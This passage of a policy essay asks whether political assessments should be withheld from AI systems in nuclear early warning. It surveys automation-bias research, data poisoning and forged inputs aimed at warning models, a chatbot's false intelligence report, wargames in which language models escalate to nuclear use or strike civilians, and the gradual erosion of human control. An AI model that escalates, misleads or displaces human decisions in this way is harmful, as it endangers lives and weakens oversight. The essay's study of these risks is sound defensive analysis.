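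His main argument, that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, was about the evidence, and in Bayes' terms it lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose only one attack in 1,000 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few. The ratio in the earlier example then falls from 9,900 to about 10. Even with the crisis prior of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a real attack drops from 50% to about 0.1%. Knowing how the opponent would fight can therefore outweigh the effect of a severe political crisis on the estimate.

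The satellite system lacked this knowledge, or at least did not use it, so the case supports the general idea that a person with additional information can catch a machine's error. It gives less support to withholding the political assessment in particular, because Petrov's belief about American strategy was long-standing and did not depend on the political situation that week. Relying on that belief was also risky. An American strike on the Soviet leadership might have begun with a handful of missiles, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did would have dismissed it.

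Petrov had other reasons too. He doubted the satellite technology, according to Physics Today, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual, although they would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. In an interview quoted in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that another group of operators told him they had registered no missiles, though he added that they were only a support service. His doubts about the technology were justified, because the Soviet Union had brought the satellites into its command system only that year. An officer who knows how a warning system tends to fail has useful private information, whether or not anyone withholds political information from the machine.

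The probable cause of the alarm also illustrates correlated evidence. Forden and colleagues think that sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile field in Montana, at a time of year when the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up. The count rose from one missile to five as different clouds reflected the light. Software that treated the five detections as independent would have sharply raised its estimated probability of an attack with each one, even though all five had the same cause.

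It is less certain that Petrov prevented a war. He judged the alarm correctly, but if he had not, several command centres above his would have assessed it and had a chance to catch the error before anyone could order retaliation. Soviet forces at the time also planned to wait for actual nuclear explosions.

### January 2020: an airliner over Tehran

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani a few days earlier, and Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq that same night. Bläsius and Siekmann write that the crew expected an American attack and presumably gave the political context too much weight. They think a machine might have decided better, because the size of the radar signal probably did not fit a cruise missile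 and a computer might have had time to check flight plans.

Iran's civil aviation authority gave a more complicated explanation in its final report of March 2021. It said the crew had moved their missile launcher and failed to realign its radar, which left their bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like an object approaching the capital. The crew failed to get a message through to their command centre and fired without permission. A Canadian government team that examined the disaster complained in June 2021 that Iran had provided little evidence for its account.

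If the Iranian account is right, a machine might not have done much better. Software connected to the same misaligned radar would have received the same false bearing and might have failed to match the aircraft to any flight plan. But the crew expected an attack, and without that expectation they would probably not have fired, even with a misaligned radar.

The case counts against human use of political context, even though the crew's political assessment was reasonable. Iran had just struck American forces, and retaliation was a real possibility. But the crew also needed to consider that most objects in the sky near an international airport are airliners. A prior has to include the opponent's intentions and ordinary facts like this one, which a frightened crew can easily forget.

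Bläsius and Siekmann describe how political events can affect the way people assess nuclear alarms. When an alarm coincides with other events, such as threats between governments, the people assessing it look for a causal connection. If they find a plausible one, they may accept the alarm as real even if the timing was a coincidence. In calm times, people tend to assume that a doubtful alarm is false. Political knowledge is therefore most likely to help when relations are good, and in a crisis it can push people towards the wrong answer.

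### Protecting the reading from the context

An expectation can raise the prior, and it can also change what people think they see in the evidence, so that the likelihood ratio is no longer independent of the politics. Forensic scientists have studied this problem in their own field, where an examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may find it easier to see a match between two fingerprints.

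The best-known experiment appears in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, a 2006 paper by the psychologist Itiel Dror with David Charlton and Ailsa Péron. The researchers gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had judged to be a match in a real case about five years before. Without revealing this, they said the prints came from a notorious FBI mistake that had linked an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004 train bombings in Madrid. They asked the examiners to ignore that background and look only at the prints. Three of the five now decided that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original match.

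Five people are far too few to measure how common the effect is. The experiment also had no comparison group that re-examined old prints without the misleading story, and the story was an unusually strong hint. In another study from 2006, Dror and Charlton had six examiners reassess eight pairs each. Some pairs came with more ordinary background information, such as a report that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed six of their 48 earlier decisions, including some where the researchers had given them no misleading context. Experts' judgments evidently vary even without a biasing story, so the five-person experiment is stronger evidence that context can change an expert's reading than it is of how often this happens.

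Forensic scientists have since designed procedures that control what an examiner learns and when. In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking for DNA evidence, in which the analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. Dror and colleagues extended the method in 2015 to other comparisons, such as fingerprints, and added limits on how far examiners may revise their first reading. Some laboratories also use a case manager, who knows the whole file and gives the examiner only what the task requires. A 2015 guideline from the European network of forensic institutes uses the likelihood ratio. The scientist reports how strongly the findings support one explanation over another, and the court combines this with the rest of the case.

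Withholding information would put the warning system in the role of the fingerprint examiner and the official in the role of the court. The comparison works best for narrow technical questions. A confession doesn't change the ridges of a fingerprint, and a crisis doesn't change the path of a warhead. Whether the machine needs protection from such context depends on its design. A signal-processing program with fixed thresholds will treat a heat signature the same way in any political climate. A language model that receives a sensor summary and an alarming diplomatic cable in the same prompt might not. The fingerprint studies tested people, so they can't establish whether a language model would be affected.

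A warning centre could also disclose information to the model in stages. One copy of the model would assess the sensor data without the political assessment and store its likelihood ratio. Another copy would then receive the political assessment and produce an overall probability, and officials would see both results. If the second copy also interpreted the sensor data differently, officials would know that the political context had influenced it. However, the machine would no longer be ignorant of that context, and officials might simply accept its complete answer.

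The same precaution could apply to the officials. If they wait until an alarm sounds to estimate the chance of an attack, the alarm may bias their view of the politics, much as the Madrid story biased the examiners' view of the prints. They could instead record an estimate at the start of every shift and update it when the political situation changes. The alarm could not influence an estimate made at six in the morning, but that estimate would be of little use if a crisis broke out at noon and nobody revised it.

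## Do people use the knowledge that the machine lacks?

An official may know that relations with an opponent are calm and still defer to a machine that reports an attack. People with private information can catch the machine's errors only if they act on that information when the machine's output contradicts it. Researchers have found that people sometimes give a machine too much weight, which is called automation bias. They have also found algorithm aversion, in which people prefer their own judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more reliable. Which tendency is more common seems to depend on the task, people's training and what they know about the machine.

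### Wrong advice about visible evidence

The most direct evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of them aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shape of the wingtip and tail. They then classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they next saw advice supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

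The main results come from the five easier rounds, where participants could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. Most cadets and most members of the public trusted what they could see. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. For only the trials where the algorithm was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

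The cadets also paid attention to the adviser's record, though it made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was a human or a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as well tested and in 4.6% when they did not, while the public barely distinguished between the two. This is mildly encouraging for withholding, because it suggests that officers adjust their trust when told about a system's limits. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results but say they cannot prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, three years after the public, and were already much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the public's 52%.

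Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. These rates are probably too high. The analysis was meant to cover only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but it includes 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easy rounds in which cadets received AI advice. There were about 524 of those rounds, since 236 cadets played five easy rounds each and four of the nine conditions included AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

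A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis came closer to the situation in a warning centre. The 113 participants read about five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but two of the three groups were shown an AI system's estimate of a 67% chance of a launch and its recommendation to strike first.

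Without AI advice, 8.8% of participants launched. The rate was 31.4% among those who had seen the AI perform well in all four earlier crises, but only 9.1% among those who had seen it give an absurdly high estimate in one of them. The groups were small. If they were about equal in size, the AI's good record led eight or nine more participants to start a nuclear war. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and no group received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to a confident adviser.

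The result does fit older research. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is a problem for missile warning, where engineers work hard to make false alarms rare, which gives officials less practice in doubting the system.

No participant in either experiment had information that the algorithm lacked. In the experiment on North Korean crises, participants could see every indicator the AI had used, and after four good predictions they could reasonably suppose that it had found a pattern they had missed. Withholding diplomatic cables from the AI would make that assumption harder to justify, at least about politics, because the AI could not have found a pattern in cables it never received. People would plausibly defer to it less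 as a result, but testing this requires experiments in which they know something that the algorithm does not.

### Doctors with the patient's history

In one such experiment in 2022, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with the help of an algorithm. Some participants also saw a photograph of the house, which the algorithm did not have. These participants used it to correct the algorithm's estimates, and together they and the algorithm did better than either alone. The result is encouraging, but a photograph of a house is easy to interpret, and nobody was under pressure.

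A larger experiment with professionals was less encouraging. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 real patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also saw the patient's clinical history, an algorithm's estimate of how likely various diseases were, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm was trained on X-rays alone, partly because privacy rules make patient histories hard to use for training. A radiologist with both the history and the estimate was therefore in much the same position as an official who has a political assessment and a machine's analysis of sensor data.

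The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, so the information that the algorithm lacked was valuable. However, the algorithm's estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They moved their answers towards its estimates, which improved their diagnoses when the algorithm was very confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

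The researchers measured the radiologists' accuracy by their agreement with five experienced chest specialists, because many of these diseases have no definitive test. The specialists had also seen the clinical histories, so some of the benefit of the history may come from giving the radiologists the same information the specialists had.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those that Bayes' rule would give. They used a formula that allows people to weight the two sources incorrectly:

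log(person's final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's signal) + d × log(odds from the person's own information)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1. If b is larger than d, the person gives the AI too much weight relative to their own information, which is automation bias. If b is smaller, the person gives it too little, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists showed automation neglect. They also treated the algorithm's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image caused the same error in both, the radiologist took the matching estimate as confirmation.

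Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a person whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still makes better decisions with it than without it. Ignoring the overlap between the two sources is worse, because it can make the AI's advice harmful. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this second mistake, which they call correlation neglect, in a general model of a person who has private information and receives a machine's recommendation.

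If the machine uses only sensor data and the official contributes only the political assessment, their information overlaps much less than that of a radiologist and an algorithm looking at the same X-ray. An official who treats the two sources as independent will then be roughly right. This is probably the best experimental argument for withholding, although Agarwal and colleagues do not make it. The benefit disappears if the official also studies the radar tracks and forms an opinion about them, which an experienced officer would find hard to avoid. Some overlap would remain even without this, because a crisis can change what the sensors pick up.

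Agarwal and colleagues conclude instead that, given the mistakes the radiologists made, it would be best to send most cases either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate, and few to a radiologist who does. A nuclear power that insists on human decisions cannot leave any alarms to an algorithm alone, but it could still ask an official for a judgment before showing them the machine's output.

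Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found a similar reluctance to rely on AI in a study of fact-checking. People gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. The best policy was to let the AI settle the cases where it was confident and leave the rest to people who could see its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost no further benefit, so, as with the radiologists, who handled which case mattered more than whether people saw the AI's advice.

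### The same weight every time

To catch errors, an official has to use private information when it matters and otherwise leave the machine's estimate alone. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested whether people do this. Participants in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Sometimes they also had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

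As the researchers expected, people averaged their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights each time. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas and a shopkeeper who has heard that a storm is coming predicts 200. If the forecast is reliable, the shopkeeper should stay close to 200, but someone who always gives the two predictions equal weight will say 150. The next week, the shopkeeper has no special information and guesses 60. Equal weighting now gives 80, when the best answer would have been close to the algorithm's 100. Using the same weights each time raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

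An official with the same habit would adjust too little when a secret ceasefire offer makes an attack very unlikely, and too much when they have only a vague feeling about the opponent. The official's average trust in the machine could look reasonable even though they got both cases wrong. This makes it hard to audit the safeguard by counting how often people overrule the machine, so an inspector would have to check whether the overrides came when the official had relevant information.

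In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on humans working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

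That pattern favours withholding as long as people are better at political judgment, and less so as models improve. But the meta-analysis compares the combination with whichever of the human or the AI does better alone, which is a demanding standard. On average, the combination beat humans working alone, which is the more relevant comparison for a government that has ruled out letting the machine decide. Most of the experiments also were not designed to give people information that the AI lacked, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when they have it.

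### A Chinese ship in the Middle East

An incident from the Iran war tests what people do outside the laboratory. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. CNN made the story public in September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources.

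An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which recounts the CNN story, notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

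According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, officials found the mistake when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. By then, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

A check of the original evidence caught the error, much as a check of other sensors ended the false missile alarm of 1979. Neither Schuler nor Ynet mentions anyone who doubted the report because of what they knew about China's intentions, or explains why officials decided to look again. Political knowledge may have helped indirectly. Anyone planning to board a Chinese ship would have known that it could lead to a confrontation with Beijing, which would be a good reason to recheck the evidence even if they believed the report. But this is speculation,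 and if the planners did think of this, they did so very late.

The chatbot had access to classified intelligence and nobody seems to have deliberately kept anything from it, so the incident did not test withholding. But it shows a problem that the laboratory experiments avoided, because the cadets and radiologists knew when they were looking at an algorithm's advice. The officials discovered that AI had helped to produce the report only when they examined it closely. Readers can't correct for what a machine lacks if they think a human analyst wrote the report. An armed force that relied on withholding would therefore have to label every AI-assisted product, list the information behind it, and keep the label whenever somebody summarised or reformatted the text. The US military is far from doing this. Schuler notes CNN's finding that different organisations use different systems and safety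 procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

The strike on the school in Minab appears to have involved the opposite problem, in which somebody knew something that could have stopped the strike but the officers approving the target did not have that information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, describes two central failures that investigators found: a missed note from an intelligence analyst that the building was a school, and military systems that did not exchange data with each other. An organisation that withholds information from its software takes on a similar risk, since it removes one way for such a note to reach the right person.

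### Doubting a machine that is right

Withholding could also make people too sceptical. An official who knows that a machine has no political information always has an excuse to reject its output, even when the output is correct and the politics are irrelevant. The fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information suggests that many people would use that excuse too often.

Knowledge that the machine lacks can also lead people to reject a correct machine judgment. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress and relied on their own judgment. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and their knowledge of this wider situation led them to distrust the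 system.

The formula for the radiologists shows roughly how much excessive doubt could harm missile warning. Suppose two independent sensors report an attack during a crisis, each with the likelihood ratio of 9,900 from the earlier example, and the prior chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. The correct odds that the attack is real are about 9,800 to 1. An official who gives the machine half its proper weight, so that b is 0.5 and d is 1, would put the chance at only about 50%.

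Whether this changes the decision depends on how much harm each of the two possible errors would do. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a person should act only if the odds that the attack is real exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a missed attack. If a government thinks a mistaken counterattack would be 100 times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack in time, it should want odds of more than 100 to 1. The official who weighs the evidence correctly would then support retaliation, but the sceptical one would not. People who think nobody should launch on warning, as Bläsius and Siekmann do, might even welcome the sceptic's mistake. They would find it harder to welcome the same mistake in a city's air defences, where people die if a real alarm is ignored and responding may mean only firing an interceptor.

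Better displays and training can reduce the problem. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong told participants which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked. Participants became better at judging when to depart from its predictions, and their error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, which reduced error by 34%. Both remedies suit withholding well, since a government that withholds information from a machine should be able to list what is missing.

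The experiment with the radiologists suggests that such a list may help only a little. Agarwal and colleagues told them that the algorithm used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its output and made them pass a comprehension test. About 60% had worked with AI tools before. They still gave the algorithm too little weight and overlooked the overlap between its reading and their own. This is possibly because they had two reasons to disagree with it, the patient's history and their own view of the image, and the instructions didn't help them distinguish the two.

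A display could separate officials' own information from the machine's evidence by asking a different question. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only they have, instead of asking for their own forecast. The paper proves in a simplified model that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgment contains random error. In a warning centre, the question might be how much more or less likely an attack is today than in an ordinary week. The official would not have to judge the radar tracks, and a simple calculator could combine the answer with the machine's likelihood ratio without passing the political assessment to the model. But officials who wanted a particular result could exaggerate their answers. Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility of such strategic behaviour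 in systems that combine people's reported beliefs with an AI's, and leave it for future research.

Simulated AI failures are an attractive exercise for warning staff, but they might also teach staff to ignore correct warnings. In the North Korean experiment, showing participants one bad failure almost eliminated the extra launches. However, the final crisis only tested what participants did when the AI was wrong, so the experiment could not have detected this side effect. Real experience has the same bias, because every nuclear alarm that officers have ever handled was false. Their exercises would therefore need to include scenarios in which the attack is real, including some that begin in a calm week when the political situation leads everyone to expect no attack.

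## Which attacks and model failures would withholding protect against?

Sunlight on clouds and a faulty chip have caused false missile alarms, and an adversary could cause one deliberately by planting false information. The AI system itself might also leak a government's secrets, recommend needless escalation, or gradually take over decisions that belong to people. Withholding the political assessment would protect the system well against forged political signals and leaks, but not the people around it. The evidence that withholding would make a model less aggressive is weak, and an organisation in a hurry could easily undo the safeguard.

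### False political signals

A deepfake is a convincingly altered or invented video, image or sound recording. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In the *Foreign Affairs* article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) warns that such a fake could convince a nuclear state's leader that an enemy first strike had begun.

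The fake could reach decision-makers directly or through an AI system. According to Dumbacher, American officials trying to verify a missile warning might check recent statements by foreign leaders, social media and foreign news as well as satellite data. An AI system that reads the same sources could base its assessment of an attack partly on a forged speech. An adversary could also let a spy steal forged documents, or poison the data that a model learns from or consults by planting false entries in it. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study of AI in nuclear command, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn that poisoned data could paralyse decision-makers as well as cause escalation.

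In the earlier example, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 9,900 meant a 0.1% chance of attack in calm times and 50% in a crisis. If the machine takes politics into account, an adversary could raise its estimate from 0.1% to 50% by forging signs of a crisis in a calm week, without tampering with any sensor. A government planning a real attack might instead forge signs of calm to lower the estimate. A machine that receives only sensor data would report 9,900 in either case.

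Officials still read the news, so the forgery could mislead them, but withholding stops it from misleading both the machine and the officials. If both rely on the forgery, the officials may treat the machine's high estimate as independent confirmation when it rests on the same fake evidence as their own judgment. Software is also easier to practise on than officials are, because an adversary who can obtain the same commercial model can try thousands of forged messages on it until one works.

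The sensors would remain as vulnerable as before. An adversary could jam a radar, use decoys or hack the link between a satellite and its ground station. An adversary could also attack a warning model through its training data. As Dumbacher points out, there have been no nuclear attacks since 1945 to learn from, so engineers would probably have to use missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. Somebody could tamper with any of these without forging political documents.

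People would also be exposed to deception, perhaps more than before, because an adversary who wanted to distort the political judgment would have to deceive them. Polina Sinovets, in an article described by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), argues that Russia's October 2022 disinformation campaign about a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material, risked a war between Russia and NATO. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes India and Pakistan seeing each other through AI-generated half-truths during their May 2025 conflict. NTI (2025), an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, lists AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security among the new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces. The most important of those people may be the least protected. Dumbacher notes that President Trump, who alone can order an American nuclear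 strike, sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them.

A government could give officials separate software that checks whether a recording is genuine, and keep the result from the warning model. Dumbacher wants intelligence agencies to track where AI-derived information comes from, and wants participants in alarm conferences to consider only verified, unaltered data. Dumbacher also argues that humans should judge an adversary's "actions, intent, and aims". Withholding would also leave that judgement to humans, but Dumbacher would do so by keeping AI out of early warning and nuclear command, except for cybersecurity, office work and simple tasks such as switching on backup power. Dumbacher would object even to an AI system that received only sensor data, because it could hallucinate an attack from that data.

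### Leaks of the political assessment

An AI system that has received a political assessment can reveal it. A user might extract it with the right questions, a supplier's employee might read it in the logs, or enemy troops might capture a laptop with the system on it. Few authors discuss this danger for political assessments in particular, but the number of companies involved gives some idea of its size. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight American decision-support initiatives from May 2024 to July 2025 that use, or probably use, language models. Ten companies took part, counting the cloud providers and Meta, whose model Scale AI adapted for military planning.

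Military contractors are often easier to hack than the armed forces. Wehsener and colleagues cite the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which hackers reached many organisations through one software supplier. Disconnecting a system from the internet helps, but the Stuxnet malware still damaged Iranian centrifuges at a site with no outside connection. Wehsener and colleagues therefore think designers should probably assume that attackers are already inside, even in nuclear command. If they are, only information the system never received is safe from leaking through it. Deleting information afterwards protects it less well, because copies may survive in backups. Protection against leaks is only a side benefit of withholding, though, since ordinary secrecy rules exist for that purpose.

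A model that never receives the assessment can still hold clues to it. The government that is secretly willing to give up a port for a ceasefire might have its staff instruct the planning assistant to ignore the port, or a minister might reject every plan to defend it. Anyone who captured the instructions or the record of rejected plans could then guess why. The staff could keep those rejections out of the system, but then the assistant would propose defending the port again the next day.

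The people who know the assessment can leak it too. The Lowy Institute reports that somebody imitated US secretary of state Marco Rubio's voice to try to get his counterparts to share information. Withholding information from AI systems would not have affected that attempt.

### Models that tend to escalate

A model might recommend a nuclear threat when a phone call would be enough, and an official under pressure might accept the advice. Researchers have looked for a tendency to escalate by having language models play governments in simulated crises.

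*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. Eight copies of a model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up at most 0.21% of actions for the other two models with safety training. For a version of GPT-4 without that training, they made up about 7%. All of these models are now obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

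Newer models used nuclear weapons far more often in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the game's random accidents made its choices more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

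GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A test without a deadline could therefore make a model look much safer than it would be during a missile alarm.

The 95% figure received a lot of press attention, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. The game's rules also favoured aggression, since the side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, and a side could win by gaining enough of it.

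A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, although they chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22%. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference probably has a lot to do with the set-up. Payne's models fought long contests that they could lose, while the models in the benchmark answered one question at a time.

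Answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. The researchers asked each question five times, and on 24% of the escalation prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Withholding information would not remove this randomness, and an official who saw only one answer would not know that the answers varied.

Drinkall looked at unlawful targeting instead of nuclear use. In 90 simulated crises across three regions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all attacked civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, against 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. Withholding the political assessment seems unlikely to help, because a model can recognise a civilian target such as a hospital without information about an opponent's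 intentions.

Payne's simulations, which had the highest rates of nuclear use, gave the models plenty of political information, including a profile of each leader and an intelligence assessment of the opponent. One side was told, for example, that the opponent's tolerance for risk was "dangerously high". Withholding would remove this kind of text, but Payne never ran the games without it, so the results don't show whether the models would have escalated less.

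Rivera and colleagues did vary the political context, in simulations that left out either the countries' history with one another or their goals, which correspond to two parts of a political assessment. Neither change significantly affected the average escalation score of the three models they tested, but GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent or nuclear actions when the countries' goals were left out. With only ten simulations per condition, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

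In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) simulated a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, with and without the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to an aircraft carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Without these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels less often and GPT-4 was more inclined to hold fire. This added caution isn't clearly an improvement, because a model told to put service members' lives first may have good reason to be quicker to shoot.

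The same experiment shows how withholding information about the opponent can worsen a model's advice. In the second stage, some teams learned that China wanted to escalate and others that it wanted to preserve the status quo. The 214 human experts and all three models responded differently in the two cases. A model without this information would have had to give the same advice in both, and that advice would probably have been too aggressive for one or too timid for the other.

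Jensen and colleagues added alarming text instead of removing it. One sentence said the crisis endangered the country's survival, and another raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Adding both increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, and did not significantly reduce it for any model. Since the second sentence practically suggests a nuclear strike, the increase may have little to do with the political situation. Changing the country made a bigger difference. Across all models, the share was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. A planner who withheld a secret assessment but named the country would still give the model political information that affects its advice.

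The wording of a crisis can change what a model chooses even when the stakes stay the same. In *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models choices with equal expected value and described the outcome either as a gain or as avoiding a loss. In a border dispute, the models chose something riskier than negotiation 75% of the time when the story stressed losses and 32% when it stressed gains. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models similar choices as pure mathematics. This is the best evidence that removing a political story can remove a bias. But the mathematical version also removed everything else about the situation, and few real military decisions would make sense in that form.

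These experiments give some reason to think alarming political text makes some models more aggressive, but they do not show that withholding would reduce escalation. They tested what models chose, and none included an official who knew the missing information and made the final decision. They also do not show what happens when the withheld information is reassuring. A model that doesn't know relations are good might mistake an exercise for preparations for war. In a sample Jensen and colleagues reviewed by hand, a quarter of the answers that advised China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A model that didn't know which country it was advising would lose that reason for restraint.

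Giving a model extra instructions might reduce escalation more than withholding information from it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, reduced the score by 48%. The researchers tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims. But an instruction to consider de-escalation is very easy to add and removes no information, so anyone who proposes withholding information to reduce escalation should first show that it works better.

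A stronger argument for withholding is that it could help officials reject bad advice, whatever the model's tendencies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict, giving them only the information available at each point, and found them generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones.

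### The gradual removal of the human

A government could lose human control of a decision without choosing to give it up. Suppose an officer studies every alert at first, then skims them after a year without mistakes, and is later told to look only at the unusual ones. Each step is reasonable if the software has performed well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in areas including early warning sensors, and may spread to decision support as confidence grows. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, discusses where AI is "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning.

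Public promises do little to prevent this. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A leader who approves whatever the software recommends would still be keeping most versions of that promise.

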